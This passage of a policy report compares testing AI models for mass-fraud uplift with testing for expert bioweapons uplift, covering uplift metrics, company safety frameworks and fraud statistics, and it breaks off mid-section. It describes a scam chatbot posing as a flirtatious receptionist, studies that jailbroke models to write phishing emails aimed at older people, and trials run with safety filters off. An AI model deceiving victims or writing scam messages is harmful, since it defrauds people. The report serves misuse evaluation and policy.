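# AI assistance for mass fraud and for expert-level weapons, and which deserves more testing

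## What is being compared and what uplift means

Criminals use chatbots such as ChatGPT much as everyone else does, to write, translate, look things up and get through more work. AI companies and some governments test new models for dangerous abilities, but they cannot test for everything, and people who work on AI safety disagree about which kind of misuse deserves more testing. One candidate is mass fraud, or deception for money on a very large scale, usually with little skill needed for each attempt. Examples include phishing (deceptive messages meant to get a click, a password or money), fake romances and phone calls in a cloned voice. The other candidate is expert-level misuse, a rare attack that normally takes specialist training and could kill very many people, such as the release of a biological weapon.

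OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a scam that the company nicknamed "Date Bait". The scammers, very likely in Cambodia, bought social media ads for a fake dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. Anyone who clicked reached a chatbot instructed to pose as a flirtatious receptionist, which steered him to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers and automated software kept the romance going until a "mentor" took over and pressed him to pay for a series of "missions", each costing more than the last. Judging by what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, they may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify either figure.

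For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received no protocol or instruction in using the equipment, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed useless ones. Half could use only the ordinary internet, while the other half could also use chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Many in that group uploaded photographs for the models to analyse.

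The scam team and the novices both got help from AI, but it's not obvious how to say who got more.

### Uplift and its baseline

The usual measure is uplift, the increase in what a person can do with an AI model compared with the tools they would otherwise use, such as web search. A chatbot that writes a phishing email provides very little uplift if the phisher could have found an equally good template with one search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that most safety testing stops too early. Testers get a model to produce something dangerous and record the result, but never find out whether a person could have done just as much harm without the model.

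Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute uses it only for help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. The term also means little until someone specifies who is being helped. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, from experience of designing such a study, that the concept becomes usable once the actor is described, with motives and resources. Safety researchers call a fuller version of that description a threat model, which states who would do harm, how, and with what result.

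Measured uplift depends on the baseline a model is compared with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy under which a model becomes dangerous when it gives "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" to a non-expert who wants a weapon, and objects that the policy never specifies how much uplift is material. Publicly available tools also include chatbots, so a tester must decide whether to compare a new model with a search engine or with last year's chatbots. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing it with earlier chatbots can be useful for judging what a particular release adds, but warns against doing this routinely because the baseline keeps rising. If five releases in a row are each 20% more helpful than the one before, the last is about 2.5 times as helpful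 as the original, even though no single step looks alarming.

Even the search-engine baseline is getting hard to hold still. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so a control group "without AI" may be getting some anyway. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots on the control group's laptops and on the network, and 4 of its 76 members still reported occasional use of AI tools to help with the study. (Leaving those four out changed none of the conclusions.)

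### The ratio and the three groups

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple number for uplift:

*U* = (performance of the human with AI) / (performance of the human alone)

A *U* of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a *U* of 5 means people did five times as well with it. At least three conditions are recommended to find out where the gain comes from: people attempt the task without the AI, using search engines and other ordinary tools; the AI attempts it alone; and people attempt it with the AI.

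Suppose that 50 people try a task with ordinary tools and 10 succeed, which is 20%. Another 50 also get a chatbot, and 30 succeed, which is 60%. Then *U* = 60/20 = 3. The researchers also run the model by itself on the same task 50 times, and it succeeds in 40 runs, or 80%. *U* is still 3, but the people with the chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone. Vaccaro and colleagues have a second ratio, which divides the performance of human and AI together by that of whichever did better alone. Here it is 60/80, or 0.75, and anything under 1 means that the two together did worse than the better one alone.

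This happens in practice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a *U* of 4.16 for novices on a set of computer-based biology tasks, but the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) covers 8,723 judgements by clinicians in six settings, and in every setting clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. The same paper also cites a counterexample, a coding benchmark on which the AI alone passed under 1% of tasks, humans alone about 19%, and the two together about 31%.

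The AI-alone condition matters for misuse in two ways. If the model alone outperforms its users, the measured *U* is probably too low for anyone who has learned not to interfere with it. And if the model can do the whole job unaided, a criminal may not need a more skilled human, which is a different danger from a novice learning faster.

### Why the same ratio means different things

*U* is a fraction whose denominator is the unaided success rate, so it can become very large when that rate is small. If 20% of people succeed unaided, *U* can't exceed 5, because the success rate with AI can't exceed 100%. If one person in 10,000 succeeds unaided, *U* can go as high as 10,000. If nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero and *U* has no upper limit. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite *U* as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has turned a person who posed no threat into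 one who does, and they want it to trigger the closest scrutiny.

That seems right as a warning, but it has problems as a measurement. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 has a *U* of 10, even though 999 in 1,000 such novices still fail. *U* is also very noisy when its denominator is small. In the laboratory trial, 5 of 76 people finished the core sequence of tasks with the internet alone and 4 of 77 with chatbots as well, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These data are consistent with chatbots cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Readers therefore need the raw counts to interpret a *U* for a very hard task.

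With fraud the denominator is nowhere near zero. Swindlers managed perfectly well by letter and telegram in the nineteenth century, and a scam team without AI already makes money. What matters is how much more it makes, and that depends on three quantities:

harm = number of attempts × success rate × loss per success

A hypothetical fraud team approaches 10,000 people a month, fools one in 1,000, and takes $5,000 from each victim. It has 10 victims a month and takes $50,000. With a chatbot, the team approaches twice as many people, its success rate rises by half, and each victim loses 10% more. It then has 30 victims a month and takes $5,500 from each, or $165,000 in total. The total is 3.3 times as large because the three improvements multiply (2 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 3.3). A trial that measured only how persuasive the messages were would report a *U* of 1.5, even though the harm had more than tripled.

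The factors may not rise together. A team that doubles its attempts may approach less promising people, which would lower its success rate. The decomposition is standard in risk analysis. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a four-factor version that splits attempts into the number of criminals and the attempts each makes in a year. They call the growth in total attempts "volume uplift" and the growth in the success rate "efficacy uplift"; for the invented team these are 2 and 1.5. They estimated that, among nine kinds of cyberattack, the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses most for phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained the increases across all nine. These estimates are rough. For most of the nine, a language model simulating security experts supplied them, and one human expert checked for implausible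 ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

Even a small proportional increase in cybercrime would cost a lot of money, because current losses are so large. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime, including online fraud, at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% rise from the central estimate would add $100 billion a year. Vaccaro and colleagues advise making a trial large enough to detect the smallest uplift that matters for safety, and give a *U* of 5 as an example. That may be a sensible starting point for weapons, but a fraud trial sized to detect a *U* of 5 could miss both the invented team's 3.3 and the rise that would add $100 billion.

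### Advice and labour

*U* also combines two kinds of help. A model can give advice to a criminal, who then does the work, or it can supply the labour itself.

Date Bait involved both advice and labour. The scammers asked ChatGPT for advice on connecting their software to OpenAI's models and updating the fake dating site. The flirtatious receptionist was labour, because without the chatbot a person would have had to type the messages. Many cases fall somewhere between. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed insiders from romance-baiting scams, in which weeks of friendly or romantic chat lead the victim into a fake investment. Workers there routinely paste a victim's messages into ChatGPT and copy the suggested reply back, so a person still handles the chat but the model writes much of it.

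The labour that AI supplies increases the number of fraud attempts more than the quality of each one. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a trafficked worker whom the Associated Press interviewed for ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), said he chatted with more than 100 people at once on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in a month, whom he reached with software built on American AI models. An experiment that gave each participant a single target and measured whether the chatbot made the participant more convincing would miss nearly all of this effect.

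For labour, the natural comparison is between the AI alone and the human alone, including their prices. In Gressel and colleagues' version of this comparison, an AI agent got 46% of volunteers to install a harmless app after a week of chat, while human partners got 18%. The ratio, about 2.6, measures how good a replacement the model is. It is not a *U*, because no human was using the AI. A good replacement can still be too expensive, and the insiders said that trafficked workers cost less than automated access to the models.

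In the laboratory, most of the chatbot's help was advice, and the novices had to handle the equipment and living cells themselves. Some requests came closer to having a model do the work, for instance when participants had it work out which DNA fragments to order. The need for physical work is a large part of why success on computer-based tasks is weak evidence of success in the laboratory.

### The expert-level case, and three views

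This report uses biological weapons as its example of expert-level misuse mainly because researchers have studied them most. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of whether language models help people with harmful tasks. Eight concern biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats, most of them biological. The ninth is a cybersecurity challenge, and none is about fraud. Biology also contrasts clearly with scams, whereas expert hacking has features of both. It needs rare skill, but it happens on a computer, where a model can supply labour as well as advice. However, a finding about growing cells may not apply to a chemical or nuclear weapon, where the hard steps are different.

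There are roughly three views on which danger deserves more testing. The first is that weapons misuse should come first, because a single success could kill very many people and nobody could undo it, so even a small uplift is worth catching before a model's release. The second is that fraud deserves much more testing than it gets, because it is already happening at enormous scale and a modest improvement in each attempt does great harm across all of them. The third is that lack of AI help is not the main obstacle to either crime. Scammers still need to reach victims and move the money, weapon-makers still need materials and hands-on skill, and on this view more testing of models would do little about any of these.

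## The case for testing weapons misuse first

People who want weapons misuse tested first worry about the harm that could follow if testers miss a dangerous capability. If testers overlook a model's ability to help with fraud, people lose money until somebody notices, but the first sign that they overlooked its ability in virology could be an epidemic. People who hold this view don't usually deny that AI is already helping scammers.

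### The argument

An epidemic could do harm on a scale that fraud would need decades to reach. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models attacks in which one person or a very small group engineers and releases a virus. The central estimate is that an attack that "takes off" would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million each. At that rate, 2.5 million deaths come to about $21 trillion, or roughly 40 years of worldwide cybercrime at Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of $500 billion a year. This comparison assumes that deaths can be given a dollar value.

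A company that finds its model helping scammers can close their accounts and protect future victims, although people who have already sent off their savings often never get them back. If a release adds $1 billion a month to fraud losses and the company takes six months to stop it, the mistake costs $6 billion. A virus, once released, spreads without further help from the model, so closing the attacker's account won't stop the epidemic. This argument is mainly about timing. Developers can leave some correctable mistakes to monitoring after release, but they have to catch uncorrectable ones before it. The argument is less clear-cut for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because their developers can't withdraw them from either scammers or terrorists.

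Fraud also happens daily, so people can learn from it, whereas weapons misuse might produce no small incidents to learn from. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for its models' most dangerous abilities, says in a footnote that past deployments are informative about existing risks, but new ones may call for safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". This is probably the weakest premise in the argument, because in Righetti's model only about 20% of attacks with an engineered virus grow into an epidemic. At that rate, an average of four attacks would fail before one succeeded, and some of those four might be noticed. But the first attack would still have a one-in-five chance of causing an epidemic, so waiting for a warning is a poor plan.

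AI may also enable weapons attacks by people who could not otherwise carry them out, whereas fraud already has plenty of capable recruits. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer such a virus today. The number rises to 981,000 in a scenario where AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise influenza and also helps plan an attack. Both figures are very uncertain (the second has a 90% range from 206,000 to 4.87 million), and the scenario is an assumption about future models. Righetti assumes that fewer than one in a million of these people would try in any given year, but the group would be eleven times as large, and an attack would take only one of them.

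Finally, a developer can act on a bad result from a weapons test. Few people have a legitimate need for help with making a dangerous virus, so a company can block such requests without annoying many customers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises automated filters against weapons help, exemptions for trusted users, and bounties for people who find ways around the filters. The Date Bait receptionist is much harder to block, because she needed only the kind of friendly, flirtatious messages that many honest users also want.

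This premise depends on what other developers do. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans for itself from those it recommends to the whole industry, arguing that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's rules let the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Even for a single company, it is hard to know when safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the directions for OpenAI's misuse safeguards "fine" but says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice.

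### What the companies test for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all built much of this view into their rules. Each sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer commits to added safeguards, and tests whether its models have reached them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind.

| Company | Dangers with thresholds | How bad the harm must be | Where fraud falls |
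|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Outside the framework, under general rules and misuse investigations |
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | "Catastrophic", such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems | No threshold; a separate Usage Policy deals with lesser harms |
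| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and loss of human control | "Severe", with no figure | Not named, though a huge manipulative scam might qualify |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm is the most exact of the three. Righetti gives its financial threshold as $100 billion, but OpenAI wrote "hundreds of billions of dollars", which presumably means at least $200 billion. Righetti's scenario adds about $100 billion a year in expected damage, which would fall short of that threshold. It would still qualify as severe harm because it also adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, and OpenAI's threshold for deaths is in the thousands.

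A bigger problem is that OpenAI's definition has no time period and no rule for adding up separate events. Global cybercrime may already cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so whether AI-assisted fraud could count as severe depends on whether OpenAI would add together millions of small thefts. Google's wording is vaguer still. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises Google for having one threshold for "significant" harm from weapons and another for "severe" harm without explaining the difference.

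Severity is only one of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Net new means the outcome could not have happened at that scale, by that actor or at that cost with the tools of an earlier year, for example 2021. Fraud might meet several of these criteria. It is clearly plausible, researchers can measure parts of it, and a scam that once needed a hundred paid typists could count as new if a chatbot runs it for a fraction of the price. Fraud does worst on the last criterion, because losses build up over months and banks, police and platforms can respond. This is an interpretation, since the framework does not apply the criteria to fraud.

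OpenAI's cyber threshold makes the exclusion of fraud look a little arbitrary. One of the company's worries about hacking is that AI will automate and scale up "the volume of existing cyberattacks". If a higher volume of existing attacks counts as a severe risk, it is hard to see why a higher volume of fraud never could.

The companies choose what to test for based partly on what they are able to test, not only on how severe the harm would be. A nuclear explosion could easily kill thousands of people, yet OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to a list for further research. It explained the move partly by saying that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The companies' agreement on biology is therefore weaker evidence for the weapons-first view than it appears.

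The rules do measure uplift against a fixed baseline, so small improvements still count as they add up across releases. OpenAI compares help for novices with the tools of 2021, Google uses a baseline without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023.

OpenAI runs automated tests before release on every new model that could plausibly reach one of its capability thresholds, and may follow up with laboratory studies and expert reviews. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological weapons if it could help someone with basic technical training create a known threat, and it then needs safeguards before outside users get it. A model that could, for instance, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat reaches the higher "Critical" threshold and needs safeguards even during development.

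### Persuasion leaves one list and joins another

OpenAI also tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it dropped the category. It said the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will instead address persuasion through the Model Spec (its description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This explanation is mostly about politics, and OpenAI gave no separate reason for leaving out persuasion for financial gain.

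Five months later, by contrast, Google's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Google said the threshold put into practice its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later gave the broader reason that, as AI becomes part of everyday life, the company needs to know that nobody can misuse it for harmful manipulation.

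A romance-baiting scam changes beliefs and behaviour over many conversations, but whether it falls under Google's threshold depends on which contexts Google has identified and what it counts as severe. The framework specifies neither, and Google still calls the threshold "exploratory". Google says the theft of manipulative models would not justify very costly security because the harm would be slower and society can defend itself. For weapons, it stresses that defences are difficult to build. So although Google added manipulation to its framework, it accepts much of the argument for treating weapons as the more urgent danger.

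OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a limited way, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which sets out how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns, and the company thinks monitoring after release may suit these better than testing before it. The framework also classes a risk as systemic if it is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, "arising from a single incident". A hundred thousand scams at $10,000 each would also cause $1 billion in losses, but not in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) says that the older framework "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks, so persuasion is still not on the main list.

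### The European list

The EU's rules leave fraud more room. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its chapter on safety and security, which applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that come with the most advanced models and can spread at scale. Developers who sign must always assess four:

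- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Manipulation here means using persuasion, deceit or tailored messages to distort the behaviour or thinking of very large groups, or of individuals with important decisions to make. The Code singles out long exchanges in which people don't realise they are being influenced. This fits a romance-baiting scam run by chatbots, although the harms the Code then mentions are to democracy and fundamental rights. Fraud could also be covered as a separate risk, because signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four, and "economic security" is among the examples of where to look.

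The Code also lists features that help to make a risk systemic. Several fit a biological attack well, since it can happen too fast for countermeasures, is difficult or impossible to reverse, and lets a few people do disproportionate harm. But another feature, that the risk grows with a model's reach, fits fraud better. Signatories commit to both model evaluations and monitoring after release for every systemic risk they identify, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's preference for handling manipulation mainly through monitoring.

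### No such attack has happened

The obvious objection is that companies are spending their effort on something that never happens, while scammers find new victims every day. Terrorists have rarely used biological weapons of any kind, as Righetti acknowledges, and no lone attacker has ever started an epidemic with an engineered virus.

The usual reply is that rare events are mostly absent even when the danger is real. If the probability of an attack is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is

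(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the yearly probability of an attack with expert-level weapons is 1%, the chance of ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. At 5% a year, the chance is still 60%. Ten years without an attack would be surprising (less than 5% likely) only if the yearly probability were about 26% or higher. Capable chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022, so most of the record without attacks predates them.

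This reply is correct, but it shows only that the silence is compatible with a serious risk. The silence is also compatible with a negligible risk, since ten quiet years are 99% likely at a yearly probability of 0.1%. Someone who began by thinking 1% and 0.1% equally plausible should shift only slightly towards the lower figure after a quiet decade, putting about 52% on it and 48% on the higher one. Support for the 1% figure therefore has to come from other evidence or reasoning. Righetti does estimate about 1% a year for a future with much more helpful AI, up from 0.15%, but bases this on a chain of judgements about ability and intent.

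If tens of thousands of people already have the skill to engineer a dangerous virus and none has started an epidemic with one, perhaps hardly anyone who could do it wants to. In that case, giving the skill to more people would add less risk than the growth in their number suggests. Advocates of testing weapons misuse first can answer that the newcomers may differ from trained virologists, with less to lose and less attachment to the field. Righetti's model allows for something like this in its AI scenario, where it doubles the share of graduates who would try in a given year, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Past years without such an epidemic can't test that assumption, because the people it concerns do not yet have the skill.

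## The case for testing fraud more

People who want more testing for fraud can point to crimes that have already happened. The UK Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) relies on a victimisation survey, which covers crimes whether or not the victims reported them. About one in 14 adults in England and Wales were victims of fraud in the year to September 2025, and fraud made up 45% of the crime in the survey. In a separate survey, a quarter of UK businesses with more than one employee had experienced fraud in the previous twelve months.

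Older people may lose more per fraud without falling for it more often, though advocates often stress that the victims are old. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) cites FBI figures in which Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or about $33,000 per victim. One of the study's volunteers, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction. In the UK, however, the largest shares of victims are aged 45 to 54 and 55 to 64, and the risk is growing disproportionately among the young.

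### Cumulative harm

Lukosiute and colleagues have developed this view most fully. They argue that company safety rules typically focus on single events that do enormous damage, whereas cybercrime does its damage through a great many small ones. Their example of a single event is WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. A high estimate of its cost is about $10 billion. They estimate that worldwide cybercrime, including online fraud, costs $500 billion a year, which is 50 times as much. The lowest figure in their range is ten times as much.

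A 2% rise in cybercrime would cost about $10 billion a year, roughly as much as another WannaCry attack. Only the WannaCry attack would meet OpenAI's $1 billion threshold, because the threshold applies to single incidents.

Lukosiute and colleagues say that this way of framing risk "may create a blind spot". They say current frameworks do not clearly address whether accumulated harm deserves similar attention, though they don't say that the companies are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes more generally that existing frameworks tend to cover only some kinds of risk.

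Doubling the amount of fraud may also more than double the harm, because more attacks and more fraud strain the people who defend against them and could make everyone less willing to trust digital systems. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest this mechanism but do not measure it.

Mistakes about fraud are correctable, as advocates of testing weapons first can reply, but correcting them after release is less reliable than it sounds because somebody has to notice them first. Estimates of yearly cybercrime losses are so uncertain that a rise of $100 billion could easily go unnoticed. A company can sometimes catch scammers among its own users, as OpenAI did with Date Bait, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with their own copies.

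Lukosiute and colleagues also think that European rules may already require companies to consider cumulative harm. The EU Code of Practice refers to "large-scale", "sophisticated" cyberattacks, but its wording doesn't require a single catastrophe. They think it could cover a large increase in smaller attacks that together pose a systemic risk. This reading seems reasonable for "large-scale" but strained for "sophisticated", which hardly describes ordinary phishing. Their partial answer is that a lot of fraud relies on personal data stolen in earlier attacks, so some fraud losses result from cyberattacks.

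None of this ranks fraud above weapons. Lukosiute and colleagues provide a baseline and leave later research to estimate how much AI adds to it. They also acknowledge that cybercrime may not be a "catastrophic risk". It is consistent to take both dangers seriously, and Righetti, one of the three researchers, also produced the bioterrorism estimates that support testing weapons first.

### Harm beyond money

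The $500 billion covers money criminals took, cleanup costs and spending on defence. Lukosiute and colleagues think the harms they left out, such as trauma and lost trust, may well exceed the direct costs. This is a judgement, since they did not try to estimate those harms.

The Home Office cites a survey of fraud victims in which 92% had emotional or mental health symptoms, 57% had a physical symptom and 63% changed their behaviour. "Symptoms" presumably covers anything from a few bad nights to a breakdown, so not all of the 92% were seriously harmed. But the psychological harm doesn't always rise with the amount stolen, and about a quarter of frauds in England and Wales involve no financial loss, so they add nothing to a count of stolen money.

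Fraud also makes people more cautious about spending and doing business. Among British businesses that had experienced it, 8% felt discouraged from going ahead with planned activities. AI may add to the distrust by giving people more reason to doubt real videos of public figures they trust. People who reported AI-enabled fraud to the City of London Police commonly described AI-generated videos in which such figures seemed to endorse an investment.

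The worst harm not counted in the financial losses may be to some of the people who send the scam messages. Criminal gangs in South-East Asia lure workers from China, India, Africa and elsewhere with offers of ordinary jobs, then hold them in compounds and force them to run scams. Those who miss their quotas face violent punishment. Lukosiute and colleagues quote UN estimates from 2023 that gangs may be holding around 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia, and they use 370,000 as a conservative figure for the whole world.

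Gangs may traffic fewer people if chatbots become cheaper and more effective than captive workers, but they may want more workers if chatbots make each one more productive. Gressel and colleagues' insiders say captive workers are still cheaper than chatbots, so a safeguard that only made scam chatbots more expensive could, in principle, keep up the demand for forced labour. More testing might reveal this problem but would not show how to solve it.

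Using these harms to compare fraud with weapons requires some caution, because a dollar figure for an epidemic would also leave out much, including survivors' grief and long illness.

### Who argues for more fraud testing

Shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023, the British consumer group Which? published *ChatGPT and Bard risk enabling new wave of convincing scams by fraudsters*. It described how Which? had got OpenAI's and Google's chatbots to write plausible messages posing as PayPal and parcel companies. Of 1,235 members Which? surveyed, 54% looked for poor grammar to help them spot a scam, and a chatbot removes that clue. Rocio Concha, Which?'s director of policy, said the summit must consider protecting people from "harms occurring here and now", and not focus solely on the long-term risks of the most advanced models.

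The British government has since moved some way in this direction. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, listed fraud among the crimes the institute would study, and announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Chemical and biological weapons remained on the list.

The most direct demand for more testing came a month later, in *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), a report for a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Its authors, who include Joe Burton, a professor of international security, and Ardi Janjeva, want the AI Security Institute to treat fraud as "an immediate priority for its misuse testing", according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI crime taskforce*. They argue that AI lets criminal groups automate their work and rapidly increase its volume, and Burton said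 AI-enabled crime already causes serious personal and social harm as well as big financial losses. They also acknowledge that criminals' use of AI is at an early stage, so much of their case depends on how fast they think it is growing. The National Crime Agency made a limited commitment to "closely examine" their recommendations, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning*.

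The AI Security Institute has built some of the tests that Burton and Janjeva asked for. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for the work in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. First, existing tests cover many kinds of misuse but may miss the risks that worry professionals who deal with crime, so police and policy specialists helped to choose and check the scenarios. Second, tests of what a model can do may overstate or understate the danger if they don't measure whether the model makes a crime cheaper, easier to take up or easier to expand.

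Their results don't help the case much. The models refused or offered only generic material in 88.5% of responses, and Mai and colleagues concluded that information from text models gives fraudsters relatively little extra help unless they make extensive efforts to get round the safeguards. Models with those safeguards removed were more useful. However, the tests used a fixed series of questions from an imaginary criminal, so they measured the models' advice but not the work they could do for a fraudster. The tests also left out cloned voices and fake video.

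Heiding and Lermen, who study phishing, found that some leading models were much more willing than others to write scam messages aimed at older people. Because a fraudster can use whichever model will write the messages, the researchers call for industry-wide safety evaluation protocols. They also suggest legally requiring AI companies to look for misuse and possibly holding them liable for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. In their experiment, 12 of 108 older volunteers clicked a link in at least one AI-written email. The experiment included no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written messages can work but not whether they work better than human-written ones.

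Not everyone who thinks fraud is neglected wants more model testing. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) calls for legislation, enforcement and public education, and mainly criticizes social media companies that carry scam advertisements. Ben Winters, the federation's director of AI and privacy, wants technology companies held accountable for their part in online scams. One proposal the group describes, a law making platforms check who their advertisers are, would not require chatbot testing.

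Advocates of fraud testing are probably a minority among AI experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks most concerned them for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, at 26.8%, and fraud was not in the top five. But the weapons and cyberattacks category combines biological weapons with malware and autonomous weapons, and nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose it, so the result is weak support for putting biological weapons first.

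### Fraud is older than AI

One objection is that criminals stole enormous sums before chatbots existed, so the $500 billion is not due to AI. In England and Wales, fraud already made up 31% of surveyed crime in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Stubbs, whose team at OpenAI investigates scam operations, described scammers as "fitting AI into an existing scam playbook".

The objection is correct, but it doesn't defeat the argument. The existing total matters only because the increase is a percentage of it:

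harm added by AI = yearly losses without AI × proportional increase due to AI

If AI doesn't increase losses from fraud, it adds no harm, however large those losses already are. Any increase should also be measured after subtracting the losses that AI helps defenders prevent. Suppose criminals' use of AI would raise losses by 15%, but AI-powered filters then prevent a tenth of the losses. Losses would rise by only 3.5% (1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035), and with slightly better filters they would fall. Lukosiute and colleagues think a net improvement is possible, but they expect large companies and rich countries to get the best defences, while small businesses and poorer countries may remain exposed.

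The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud in the United States at $6.3 billion in 2025, but the increase in fraud caused by AI could be well below or well above that. Some of those scammers would have stolen the same money without AI, and other victims never learn that a chatbot wrote the messages they received.

The totals are too uncertain to show the increase, so Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for indirect signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, criminals discussing AI tools on their forums, and changes in whom fraud gangs recruit. A standing panel of experts would then judge whether AI had raised the damage from a particular crime by, say, 20%. A further difficulty, according to the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, is that fraudsters hide what they do and reports of their crimes don't always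 specify which model they used.

That difficulty is a reason to run controlled tests because, unlike crime statistics, they can compare fraud with and without AI. It is not evidence that the increase is large, so someone who believes that AI has raised fraud losses by 20% needs some other reason to think so.

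## The case that AI is not the main obstacle in either crime

AI may have added little to fraud because writing a convincing message was never the hard part. Sceptics argue similarly that someone who has read all the right papers on weapons still has to do the laboratory work. On this view, testers should be finding out what criminals lack instead of measuring what models do well.

### A chain with one narrow step

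A crime is usually a chain of steps, and the step with the least capacity limits the rest. Suppose a fraud gang has these capacities:

| Step | Frauds the gang can handle in a month |
|---|---|
| Contacting people | 400 |
| Persuading them | 100 |
| Taking payment | 60 |
| Cash-out (moving the money to where the gang can spend it) | 20 |

The gang completes 20 frauds a month, the smallest of the four numbers. If a chatbot doubles the gang's capacity for persuasion from 100 to 200, the total stays at 20, whereas doubling the capacity for cash-out raises the total to 40.

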